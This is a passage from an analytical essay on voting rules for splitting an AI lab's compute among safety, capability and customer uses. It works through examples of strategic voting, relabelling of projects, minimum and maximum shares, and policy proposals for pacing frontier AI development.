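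Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, had about 2,000 American online workers adjust a budget instead of comparing finished ones. The budget covered three areas of federal spending and income tax. Each worker could change the current figures only up to a limit, which shrank over time, and later workers started from the results. When each item had its own limit, all six runs ended at the same budget. When the limit applied to the sum of the changes or the sum of their squares, different runs ended at different budgets.

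The six runs agreed, which is consistent with voters judging each item separately, as ℓ1 voters do. However, the workers gave some items more weight than others. When the current figure was far from their ideal, they used 74% of the allowed movement on the items they had ranked most important and 61% on the least important. They left some movement unused even though moving one item didn't reduce how far they could move another, so Garg and colleagues conclude that people are nearly indifferent over wide ranges. This evidence applies imperfectly to compute, because a lab can't allocate chips it doesn't have, whereas a government can run a deficit.

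The experiment also casts doubt on the ideals voters report. When the researchers asked workers directly for their ideal budget, the most common answer for every item was the slider's starting position, which was the current budget. If a lab pre-fills the ballot with last quarter's split, it may get much the same split back.

### What survives without ℓ1 distance

Most of this evidence does not undermine truthful voting between safety and capability, because median rules are truthful for any single-peaked preferences, and star-shaped preferences are the same as single-peaked ones when compute has only two uses. The median rule with uniform phantoms also remains proportional and Pareto optimal.

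Claims about total satisfaction are less secure. In the committee whose members want 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 safety blocks, the plain median of 4 has the smallest total distance from what members want. But if everyone minds a missing safety block three times as much as a surplus one, total dissatisfaction is 52 at 4 blocks and 40 at 8, the lowest possible total. Uniform phantoms, which give safety 8 blocks, then do better than the plain median even on total satisfaction.

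With three or more uses, members can gain by lying if they care even slightly more about one use than the others. Suppose three members divide 20 blocks among capability, safety and a reserve for urgent jobs. The first wants (10, 10, 0), the second (14, 4, 2) and the third (8, 12, 0). Under the independent markets rule, the phantoms stop at 0, 4.5, 9 and 13.5, and the result is (9, 9, 2).

The first member now copies the third member's ballot and reports (8, 12, 0). The capability median falls to 8, so the phantoms rise to 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the safety median rises to 10.

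| First member's ballot | Result | ℓ1 distance from (10, 10, 0) | Distance if safety counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (9, 9, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| False | (8, 10, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The lie leaves the member's ℓ1 distance unchanged, because the member gains a safety block and loses a capability block. If the member gives safety any extra weight, they do better by lying. FloorIM, the whole-block version, gives the same two results.

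The ℓ1 guarantee still limits what such a member can gain by lying. Suppose their most important use counts w times as much as their least important one. If we set the smallest weight to 1, their weighted distance from any outcome is between 1 and w times the ordinary ℓ1 distance. A lie can't reduce the ordinary distance, so an honest ballot never leaves the member more than w times as dissatisfied as the best lie would. This protection is strong if safety counts 20% more than the other uses, but weak if it counts ten times as much.

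A lab can't fix this by finding a rule that works for all reasonable preferences. Brandt and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhou that every truthful rule is dictatorial if voters may have any quadratic preferences and the possible outcomes vary in more than one dimension. Quadratic preferences depend on the squares and products of the gaps between the outcome and the voter's ideal, and they allow different weights for different uses. To design a better rule for three uses, the lab would need to know how members' satisfaction falls as the outcome moves away from their ideal.

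### Preferences based on ratios

Brandt and colleagues propose replacing distance with the smallest ratio, which economists call Leontief utility. A member with ideal p gets this satisfaction from outcome a:

u(p, a) = min (aⱼ / pⱼ), taken over the uses j that the member wants.

If a member wants 12, 6 and 2 blocks and gets 12, 7 and 1, the ratios are 1, 1.17 and 0.5, so the member's satisfaction is 0.5. If any use the member wants gets no compute, satisfaction is zero.

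They recommend the Nash product rule for these preferences. It chooses the split that maximises the product of the members' satisfactions. Suppose two members divide 30 blocks among capability, safety and monitoring. One wants 24 for capability and 6 for safety, and the other wants 24 for capability and 6 for monitoring.

| Rule | Result | First member's smallest ratio | First member's ℓ1 distance |
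|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (24, 3, 3) | 50% | 6 |
| Independent markets | (18, 6, 6) | 75% | 12 |
| Independent markets, if the first member reports (25, 5, 0) | (19, 5, 6) | 79% | 12 |
| Nash product | (20, 5, 5) | 83% | 10 |

The first member gains by lying under independent markets if they care about ratios, but no lie helps them under the Nash product rule. We can also check the Nash result by giving each member half the budget to allocate. A split maximises the product exactly when every member can put their whole share into the uses where their ratio is smallest. The first member's ratios for capability and safety are both 5/6. They put 10 blocks into capability and 5 into safety, while the second member puts 10 into capability and 5 into monitoring, for a total of (20, 5, 5).

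For members with ratio preferences, the Nash product rule is Pareto optimal. It also satisfies core fair share, a guarantee for groups that no truthful rule can give under ℓ1 distance when there are at least three uses and three voters, and no group can gain by lying together. Brandt and colleagues also prove that it is the only continuous rule that gives groups both of these protections. With two uses, it gives the same result as uniform phantoms.

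These strong results depend on an assumption that did even worse than ℓ1 distance in the poll that compared the two. Ratio preferences can also be strange for compute. A member who wants 18 blocks for capability, 1 for safety and 1 for monitoring would mind losing half a block of monitoring as much as losing 9 blocks of capability. The rule also has to give something to every use that any member wants, however little support it has. If several members add small projects, the lab may have to fund projects too small to run, and rounding their shares down to zero would leave their supporters with no satisfaction.

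### Projects with a minimum size

A project that is useless below a certain size can make even the two-way vote manipulable. Suppose the committee member who wants 8 safety blocks wants them for a single experiment that needs all 8. With fewer blocks the experiment can't run, so the member would rather give all the compute to capability than waste some of it. Their satisfaction therefore peaks at both 8 and 0.

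Suppose the member who wants 16 blocks for safety needs all 16 for a single experiment, and fewer would be useless. Under the plain median, honest ballots of 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give safety 4 blocks, which are wasted. If that member reports 0 instead, safety gets 2 blocks and capability gains the other 2. Uniform phantoms have the same weakness. Honest ballots give safety 8 blocks, and the member can reduce the waste to 4 by reporting 0. A capability researcher planning one large training run may have the same reason to lie.

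Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences*, study such preferences using the example of a school that families want near their homes but not next door. They find no deterministic rule that protects against groups who lie together, treats everyone alike and moves the school along with the families. They also propose a random rule, which finds the median home and then tosses a coin to choose between that family's two favourite sites. This rule is truthful on average, but the proof relies on every family's two sites being the same distance apart. Committee members with projects of different sizes wouldn't meet that condition.

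Political preferences can also have two peaks. The authors describe work by Egan on American surveys from 1964 to 1970, in which many people ranked the existing policy in Vietnam below both withdrawing entirely and taking a stronger stand. A lab that knows about a large project in advance can treat it like a campus that can't be divided, and hold a yes-or-no vote on it before dividing the remaining compute.

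### Uses that depend on each other

Some safety research studies frontier models, which the lab must first train with capability compute. This causes little trouble in a two-way vote, because a safety supporter who needs a new model can account for it by giving capability work a larger share in their ideal split.

When the lab divides compute among three uses, the best amount for one may depend on how much another gets. Suppose a member wants (15, 2, 3) for capability, safety and monitoring because every five blocks of training need one block of monitoring. If capability gets only 10 blocks, the lab needs only 2 for monitoring. The member would then prefer (10, 8, 2) to (10, 7, 3), because the third monitoring block would go unused. But the ℓ1 distance from the member's ideal is 12 for (10, 8, 2) and 10 for (10, 7, 3), so the model wrongly ranks (10, 7, 3) higher. The lab could avoid this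 by treating training and its monitoring as a single use.

### Disagreement about facts

Two members can want the same things from AI and still vote for different splits because they disagree about how much safety compute reduces risk. The budget aggregation model treats each member's preferred split as a fixed taste. It gives the lab a way to combine the splits, but it doesn't cover whether either member is right or how they should learn from each other.

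*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the best split can depend on such facts. In its model, a regulator divides one lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model runs from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. It may not delay any capability milestone by more than a year, or deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period.

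Danger grows with capability. Some of it accumulates each month the lab stays at a given level, and some comes from each step to a stronger model. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Slower capability research gives the lab more time to build this knowledge, but also keeps it at each dangerous level for longer.

The starting split is 50% capability, 5% safety and 45% customers, and compute doubles every six months. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early in the period, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at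 25%, it falls to 14%.

These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Comparisons between assumptions are more useful for a vote than the numbers themselves. The table shows the best splits among those that stay the same throughout the period.

| What a member believes | Capability | Safety | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% |
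| Customers can never use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% |

With 20 blocks, two members who held these beliefs would vote for roughly (10, 3, 7) and (8, 3, 9), although they share the same aim.

Beliefs about safety research have a similar effect. If it is only a tenth as productive as in the baseline, the best capability share in the second row rises from 40.7% to 50%. If the lab learns nothing about safety, with or without dedicated compute, moving compute from capability to safety increases the danger because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level. A member who cares only about safety could therefore vote for more capability compute. Members may also disagree about whether safety work becomes more productive as models improve. Gan finds that the lab should shift safety compute towards the end of the period, relative to customers' compute, only if the productivity of safety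 work more than triples over that period.

The case for taking compute from customers also weakens if each further cut hurts them much more than the last, and how much weight to give those losses is partly a moral question. Gan models only one lab, uses a deadline to represent its rivals, and assumes that the danger ends when the period ends. Members could reasonably reject any of these assumptions.

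The result of a truthful vote can fail to reflect what members collectively know. Suppose three members agree that safety should get 12 blocks if safety compute works well and 2 if it barely works. They start out thinking the two cases are equally likely, and each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A member whose test is favourable thinks there is an 80% chance that safety compute works well, and votes for the weighted average, 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 blocks.

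If all three tests are favourable, all three members vote for 10 blocks, and any rule that follows a unanimous vote gives safety 10. But three favourable tests together raise the probability to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%, which supports 11.8 blocks. The members would have voted for 11.8 if they had compared results first, so a lab should have members share their evidence before they vote. If their aims differ, some may exaggerate their findings, and a truthful voting rule can't prevent that.

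## Who defines the uses and sets the limits

A truthful rule gives members no reason to misstate their preferences, but someone has to list the uses before anyone votes, and that list can change the result as much as a lie could. Suppose the person who prepares the ballot for the committee of five splits capability into pretraining, in which a new model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which teaches it to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. The members still want 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of the 20 blocks to go to safety, and each wants to divide the rest equally between the two capability uses, so they vote 9, 9, 8, 6 and 2 for each use.

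### Splitting a use in two

Nobody's wishes have changed, but the independent markets rule now gives safety 5 blocks instead of 8.

| Uses on the ballot | Phantoms when they stop | List for safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, capability | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, **8**, 8, 12, 16, 16, 20 | (8, 12) |
| Safety, pretraining, post-training | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 | 0, 2, 2, 2.5, 4, **5**, 7.5, 8, 10, 12.5, 16 | (5, 7.5, 7.5) |

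In the second vote, the list for each capability use is 0, 2, 2.5, 5, 6, **7.5**, 8, 9, 9, 10, 12.5. The medians add up to 20 while the phantoms are still close together, so the phantoms stop earlier than they did with two uses.

The cause is easier to see in the equivalent voting game, where members have one credit for each use. With two uses, members spend 2 credits on safety and 3 on capability, so safety gets two fifths of the blocks. Splitting capability gives every member another credit that they can spend only on capability work. The three members who want the least safety work now spend one credit on pretraining and one on post-training. The totals are 2 for safety, 3 for pretraining and 3 for post-training, so safety gets two eighths of the blocks.

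Splitting capability into three equal uses would cut safety to 4 blocks, and ten uses would cut it to 2.6. Safety supporters could do the same. Two equal safety uses would leave safety's total at 8, but four would raise it to 10. If the lab splits every use into the same number of equal parts, and members want equal amounts for the parts of each use, safety gets 8 blocks again. FloorIM doesn't prevent the problem either. With capability split in two, it gives safety 5 blocks, pretraining 8 and post-training 7, if pretraining comes first in the order.

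The utilitarian rule gives safety 4 blocks on both ballots. With three uses, its phantoms stop at 20, 20, 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the result is (4, 8, 8). Splitting capability doesn't affect safety here because all members agree on how to divide the capability compute. When they disagree, the utilitarian rule can do much worse than independent markets. Suppose two members want all 20 blocks for safety, and the other three each want all 20 for a different kind of capability work.

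| Rule | Safety's blocks if capability is one use | Safety's blocks if capability is three uses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 20 |
| Independent markets | 8 | 8 |

Each block of safety work has two supporters. Each block of capability work has three if the ballot lists capability as a single use, but only one if it lists the three kinds of capability work separately. Whoever writes the list can therefore give the entire budget to either side.

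The lab can avoid both problems by holding two votes. Members first divide the budget between safety and capability, and then vote on what percentage of the capability blocks goes to pretraining. With uniform phantoms, the committee of five gives safety 8 blocks in the first vote, whatever happens in the second. Members who judge results by ℓ1 distance still do best by voting truthfully in the first vote. If safety ends up d blocks further from a member's ideal, the gaps for pretraining and post-training can shrink by at most d in total, because only d blocks have moved. The second vote is also a two-way vote, so a median rule works there too. But someone still has to decide which uses belong together, and a project such as monitoring could go in either group.

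### Where safety ends and capability begins

Proposals to slow AI development by limiting capability compute need to define capability work. Two proposals published in November 2026 are detailed enough for a lab to borrow from. Westover and Sheffield want a definition such that restricting the work it covers would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies redescribe their projects to escape the limit, and experts would mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

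Counting everything a lab does as capability work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want to let companies use the remaining compute for safety. They also want the public to keep access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would exempt what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development, but would consider dropping either exemption if it proved too hard to judge. They ignore activities that use little compute.

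Dean and Larsen start from what the compute does. They count any compute with a positive effect on capability as capability compute, even if the same work also helps safety. In their accounts, the main kinds of work go in these categories:

| Work | Category |
|---|---|
| Training more capable models | Capability |
| Experiments to improve algorithms and data | Capability |
| Generating or filtering training data | Capability |
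| Running models inside the lab to support any of this | Capability |
| Research that advances both safety and capability | Capability |
| Research with minimal effects on capability | Non-capability research |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | Safeguards |
| Answering customers, if the lab then trains on the data | Capability |
| Answering customers otherwise | Serving customers |
| Spare, broken or newly installed chips | Idle |

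Taken literally, "any positive effect" would make almost all research count as capability work, since most of what a lab learns about its models could help someone improve them. Dean and Larsen therefore exempt research with minimal effects on capability. They admit they can't give a precise definition, but say the exact line matters little as long as a lab can't use its non-capability compute to advance capability much.

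That test suits a limit on capability work, where the worse mistake is to miss a capability project. A committee voting on a split may care as much about the opposite mistake, wrongly counting a project as capability work. Suppose a project needs 3 blocks, makes models easier to monitor and also makes training cheaper. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, it competes with training runs for the capability share, and the people who allocate that share may give little weight to its safety benefits. If the committee counts it as safety work instead, a vote for 8 safety blocks leaves only 5 for other safety work.

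Either definition can work if members know it before they vote, because they can adjust their ideal splits to fit. A member who wants 8 blocks for other safety research and supports the mixed project would ask for 11 under the broad definition of safety and 8 under the narrow one. The ballot would have to show where the large existing projects belong. Otherwise, members may write the same number with different definitions in mind.

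### Relabelling after the vote

If the head of a capability team gets a project reclassified as safety work after the vote, the real split changes although the official one doesn't. Suppose safety wins 8 blocks and the lab then counts a 3-block capability project as safety work. Safety research gets only 5 blocks, and capability work gets 15. For a member who wanted only 2 safety blocks, the ℓ1 distance from the real split is 6 instead of 12. The definition of a truthful rule doesn't cover this gain, because the definition only compares the results of different ballots, on the assumption that the lab carries out each result as announced.

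Members who expect relabelling have a reason to change their ballots. If all five expect safety to lose 3 blocks this way, they ask for 5, 5, 7, 11 and 19 blocks to end up with the 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 they want. Each member is still voting honestly for the official split they prefer.

| Rule | Real safety blocks if the relabelling is a surprise | Real safety blocks if everyone expects it |
|---|---|---|
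| Plain median | 4 − 3 = 1 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Uniform phantoms | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

The plain median fully corrects for relabelling that everyone foresees, because it moves with the ballots. Uniform phantoms don't correct for it here, because the result sits on a phantom, and phantoms don't move when members raise their ballots. In practice, members would probably disagree about how much relabelling to expect, and a board reading the ballots couldn't tell which members wanted more safety work and which distrusted the labels.

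The voting rule can't check whether projects are labelled correctly, so other checks are needed. Dean and Larsen propose that people and AI systems work together to classify jobs from the lab's logs. The lab would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects labelled as non-capability work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a mislabelled project took a tenth of that compute, the chance that 30 independent draws would include it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For a project that took 2%, the chance is only 45%. In either case, somebody would still have to recognise the project as capability work from its description. Dean and Larsen also expect that a lab's chief executive and board would check the labels more carefully if they were legally liable for false figures.

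In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a way to avoid most of these judgements. A company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety compute. If it used that compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing the lab's most advanced methods if they have to publish them, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability work, and let auditors approve exceptions.

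Publication would deter a company more than an individual team. A team leader who wants to train a better model may not mind much if rivals learn from it, but executives would, so they have a reason to police the labels.

### Proposals to fix the shares from outside

Some proposals would take part of the decision away from the lab. For Dean and Larsen's invented lab, which cuts capability compute from 66% of the total to 20%, their post on the AI Futures Project's blog gives the full breakdown:

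| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

About 70% of the compute that leaves capability work goes to customers. If all non-capability research is safety research, safety's share of research compute rises from 5.9% to 36.7%, but its share of all compute rises only from 4% to 11%. Gan models the separate question of whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research.

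Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability compute at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly speeding up AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up more durable rules. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

The same month, ptd (2026) called for a minimum safety share in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. The 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. The threshold of 205 comes from comparing AI attacks with Chernobyl. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time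 of that attack scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, a rise from 169 to 205 multiplies it by about 150, which turns $3–6 billion into $440–880 billion.

Neither half of this argument gives much support to the exact numbers. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified. Spending on reactor safety also resembles compute for monitoring and misuse classifiers more than compute for safety research, so the nuclear figure is weak evidence for how much research a lab should do. But ptd defends 25% mainly as something labs might accept, and says it isn't enough. If the 25% refers to research compute, it is still about four times the share that Anthropic measured for safety research.

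A constant share may also slow development at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the extra time gained by such a limit comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, when it is worth less. It would prefer limits on the estimated risk from each company, if independent assessors could apply them well. It still defends compute shares because they are easier to verify, harder for companies to argue down and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

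Some proposals would limit something other than the split. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. A lab would stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is a useful research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in post-training. Under a loss limit, a committee could keep voting on the whole budget, but its capability blocks might be worth less once the lab reached the limit.

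Labs could also restrict which models they use for AI research, for example by waiting several months before using a new one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that a cap on capability compute is about as good as this delay, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows development immediately and the delay has more lasting benefits. Lifland argues that even a delay requires audits of how a lab uses its compute, since the lab could otherwise run newer models on chips nobody checks.

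The main argument against imposing any of these limits now is that they could slow AI development, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns could mean slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. IFP would shift resources away from automated AI research only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what slowing down would mean in practice, which lets opponents attack plans that supporters don't hold. He wants the details worked out soon because he expects governments to act eventually and thinks they will otherwise adopt a flawed plan.

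### Voting under a minimum share

With two uses, a lab can impose a minimum share without giving anyone a reason to lie. A 25% minimum for safety is 5 of the committee's 20 blocks. The lab takes the median as usual and raises it to 5 if it is lower. Raising every phantom below 5 to 5 before the vote would give the same result, so the rule is still a median with fixed phantoms.

| Rule | Phantoms with the minimum | Sorted list | Safety before | Safety after |
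|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 5, 5, 5, 20, 20, 20 | 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, **5**, 8, 16, 20, 20, 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Uniform phantoms | 5, 5, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, **8**, 8, 12, 16, 16, 20 | 8 | 8 |

Members who want fewer than 5 blocks can still say so on their ballots. These ballots have the same effect as ballots of 5, but the board learns from them that three of the five members consider the minimum too high.

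The lab could instead reserve 5 blocks for safety and let members vote on the other 15. This is also truthful, but under uniform phantoms it gives safety supporters more power. If one member wants everything to go to safety and the other four want nothing to, safety gets 5 blocks when members vote on all 20 and the lab raises the result to the minimum. If the lab reserves 5 blocks first, the vote adds a fifth of the remaining 15, and safety gets 8. A regulation that requires "at least 25%" without specifying the method would allow both versions.

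A maximum share works the same way. On a two-way ballot, limiting capability to 20% of the compute means giving safety at least 16 of the 20 blocks, and both median rules return exactly 16. Members who wanted capability compute to go to customers instead would need a third use on the ballot. Moving-phantom mechanisms can also guarantee a minimum when there are three or more uses. A minimum of 5 blocks for safety would stop anyone from pushing its share lower by dividing capability into more and more uses.

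Strict limits can leave members little to vote on. The AI Futures Project suggests that, at a later stage, customers should get at least 70% of compute and published safety research at least 25%. If the 20 blocks were the lab's entire compute, these minimums would reserve 14 blocks for customers and 5 for safety, leaving the committee in control of one block.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on research compute and a tax below the cap that rises with the amount used. A tax on capability compute would still let members vote on all 20 blocks, but those who cared about the lab's finances would probably want fewer capability blocks. The tax would change what they wanted before they voted, so it would give them no new reason to lie under a median rule.

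### Who controls the total

A vote on research compute can't protect safety researchers if executives can shrink the total. Suppose a lab has 40 blocks, of which customers get 20 and the committee divides the other 20. Demand from customers rises, and the executives give them 4 more, which leaves the committee with 16. The uniform phantoms move to 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 and 16, and safety gets 6.4 blocks instead of 8, even if every member still wants the same number of safety blocks.

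Under the plain median, safety keeps its 4 blocks if members still want 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 blocks. If they instead want the same percentages as before, each member's ideal shrinks by a fifth and safety gets 3.2 blocks.

A minimum share has the same weakness unless it is a share of all the lab's compute. A minimum of 25% of research compute falls from 5 blocks to 4 when the executives move those 4 blocks to customers, while a minimum of 25% of all compute stays at 10. Executives who disliked a large safety share could reduce the first minimum this way without relabelling anything, and they could give a good commercial reason for it.

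Before the vote, the lab could fix the total and decide how to divide any cut if customers need more compute during the quarter. If customers need 4 of the 20 blocks and the capability share absorbs the whole cut, safety keeps its 8 blocks and capability falls from 12 to 8. If both shares lose a fifth instead, safety gets 6.4 and capability gets 9.6. Members who know the rule can take it into account when they vote, as they can with a definition of safety work.

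## How voting inside organisations differs from the model

Even if a lab defines its uses of compute well and fixes the total, the voters are colleagues who talk to each other, answer to managers and expect to vote again next quarter. The proofs of truthfulness leave all of this out. For example, the proof by Freeman and colleagues covers only one member lying at a time.

### Members who vote as a group

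When compute has only two uses, a group of voters doesn't benefit from coordinating their ballots. Suppose a median rule with fixed phantoms gives safety x blocks, and some members change their ballots to raise the result. The median can rise above x only if at least one of them replaces a ballot of x or less with a higher one. That member wanted x or less, so the change leaves them worse off. The same argument applies to a group that tries to lower the result.

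When compute is divided among three uses, a group of members can gain by misreporting together. Suppose three members are dividing 6 blocks of compute. One wants all 6 for capability, one wants all 6 for safety and one wants all 6 for monitoring. The safety and monitoring supporters agree to each ask for 3 blocks for safety and 3 for monitoring. The table shows what happens under the independent markets rule.

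| Who asks for half safety, half monitoring | Capability | Safety | Monitoring | Safety supporter's distance | Monitoring supporter's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all honest) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Only the safety supporter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The deal helps both partners and hurts the capability supporter, whose distance rises from 8 to 9.6. Under the utilitarian rule, the same deal gives safety and monitoring 3 blocks each and capability none.

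In the last row, the monitoring supporter breaks the promise and votes honestly. They do better than if they had kept it, and the safety supporter does worse than with no deal. Under a truthful rule, a partner never loses by breaking such a promise, so the deal holds only if the partners trust each other or can punish a breach.

### Trading votes

Members can also trade support between separate decisions, even if each decision divides resources between only two uses. Suppose the committee of five, whose members want 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 safety blocks, also divides 20 new posts between research and product teams. The member who wants 4 safety blocks wants 8 research posts, and the member who wants 8 safety blocks wants 4 research posts. The other three each want as many research posts as safety blocks. Under the plain median, honest ballots give safety 4 blocks and research 4 posts.

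The two members in the middle now trade favours. Each reports 8 in the vote where they want 4, which raises both results to 8. Each loses 4 in one vote and gains 4 in the other, so both benefit if each cares more about the vote in which they gain. The two members who want 2 lose in both votes. The total ℓ1 distance rises from 40 to 48 in each vote.

Keeping the ballots secret doesn't stop this trade, because the partners can tell from the published results whether each of them kept the promise. Holding the votes on different days makes the trade riskier, since whoever receives the first favour may not return it. But colleagues who will work together for years have good reasons to return favours.

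Some voting rules reward voters for trading support within a single vote. Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, has let selected voters called badge-holders divide its OP tokens among projects that have already proved useful. Its first round used quadratic voting, which counts a voter's support for a project as the square root of the tokens they give it. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how two voters can exploit this rule. Suppose each has 100 tokens and cares about only one project, a different one for each voter. If each gives all their tokens to their own project, each project gets √100 = 10 units of support. If each gives 50 tokens to each project, each project gets 2√50, or about 14.1. If the rule took the mean of the votes instead, this trade would not change either project's result.

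### Weights, chairs and visible ballots

A lab may want to give senior researchers more say. A median rule can do this by counting their ballots more than once. If one ballot counts three times, the five-member committee votes as if it had seven members. The rule then needs eight phantoms instead of six, and uniform phantoms are 2.86 blocks apart.

| Ballot that counts three times | Safety under the plain median | Safety under uniform phantoms |
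|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 |
| One of the ballots for 2 | 2 | 5.7 |
| The ballot for 16 | 8 | 8.6 |

Fixed weights, like moving phantoms, keep the rule truthful, but they can strongly affect the result. Under the plain median, a member with more than half of the total weight decides the split alone. Under uniform phantoms, a member with five ninths of the weight can secure five ninths of the budget for either safety or capability work.

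A chair gains power if the committee settles the uses one after another. Puppe and Rollmann mention a rule that takes the median for each use in a fixed order and gives whatever remains to the last. If three members dividing 6 blocks vote (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3), every median is 3, so the first two uses on the agenda get 3 blocks each and the last gets nothing. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which use gets nothing. Moving-phantom mechanisms avoid this by settling all the uses at once.

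Managers who can see the ballots create a different problem. Under the plain median, the members who want 8 and 16 safety blocks can both report 4 without changing the result. They have a reason to do this if they think their manager disapproves of people who ask for more safety compute. The board would then see ballots of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, and conclude that nobody wants more than 4. Truthfulness doesn't prevent this, because it means only that members can't get a result they prefer by lying. When a lie wouldn't change the result, even slight pressure from outside the vote can persuade a member to tell it.

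Publicity may also discourage selfish votes. Optimism made ballots public in its fourth round, according to its *Retro Funding 4*. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) notes that the voters, called badge-holders, may consider how their votes look to others, and that the risk to their reputation could deter manipulation. A lab whose staff vote on their own teams' compute might want some of that restraint. But the lab's researchers report to people who would read their ballots, which badge-holders generally don't. Removing the names wouldn't protect the members of a committee of five, since everyone could probably guess who asked for 16 blocks.

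### Votes that repeat

When a lab votes every quarter, a member may lie now to get a better result later. Suppose the lab lets safety's share change by at most 2 blocks a quarter so teams can plan. Safety has 4 blocks today. The member whose ballot decides the median wants 4 this quarter and 10 in each of the next two, when a new model will need testing.

| Ballot this quarter | Safety blocks in the three quarters | Total gap from 4, 10 and 10 |
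|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 4, 6, 8 | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 6, 8, 10 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |

If only one quarter mattered, no member could gain by lying, because the limit only sets a minimum and a maximum for the median. The member gains by lying because this quarter's result restricts the next one. Without the limit, they could vote for 4 now and 10 later.

Whoever runs a repeated vote also learns members' wishes from earlier ballots. Under a truthful rule, colleagues couldn't use this information to exploit an honest member, but someone could use last quarter's ballots to choose new phantoms. The lab could prevent this by fixing the phantoms for a year or more.

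Pre-filling the form with last quarter's split could also sway the ballots, as the sliders' starting positions apparently did in the experiment by Garg and colleagues. This may also have happened in Optimism's sixth round, where the voting software offered a default ballot that gave a few projects much more than the rest. Open Source Observer, which analyses the rounds, counted 35 very even ballots in the fifth round and only one in the sixth. The voters and the projects had changed too, so the default may not explain the whole difference. A lab can avoid the risk by giving members a blank form.

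### When executives can overrule the result

If executives ignore the vote 70% of the time, regardless of how members vote, honest voting is still a member's best strategy. An honest ballot counts in the other 30% of cases and does no harm in the rest. Members do, however, have less reason to think hard about their choices.

Committee members do have a reason to lie if the executives' decision depends on the result. Suppose safety has 1 block now, and the executives want it to have 4. The executives adopt the committee's result only if they prefer it to the current split, so they accept anything above 1 and below 7. With uniform phantoms, honest ballots of 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 produce a result of 8, so the executives reject it and safety stays at 1.

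| Ballots | Result of the vote | What safety gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 8, 16 (honest) | 8 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 4, **6**, 16 | 6 | 6 |
| **20**, 2, 4, 6, 16 | 8 | 1 |

The member who wants 8 blocks for safety can report 6 instead, which the executives accept. But a member who wants only 2 prefers 1 block to 6, and can make the executives reject the result again by asking for all 20 blocks to go to safety. A board that read this ballot would think the member wanted far more safety work than they do.

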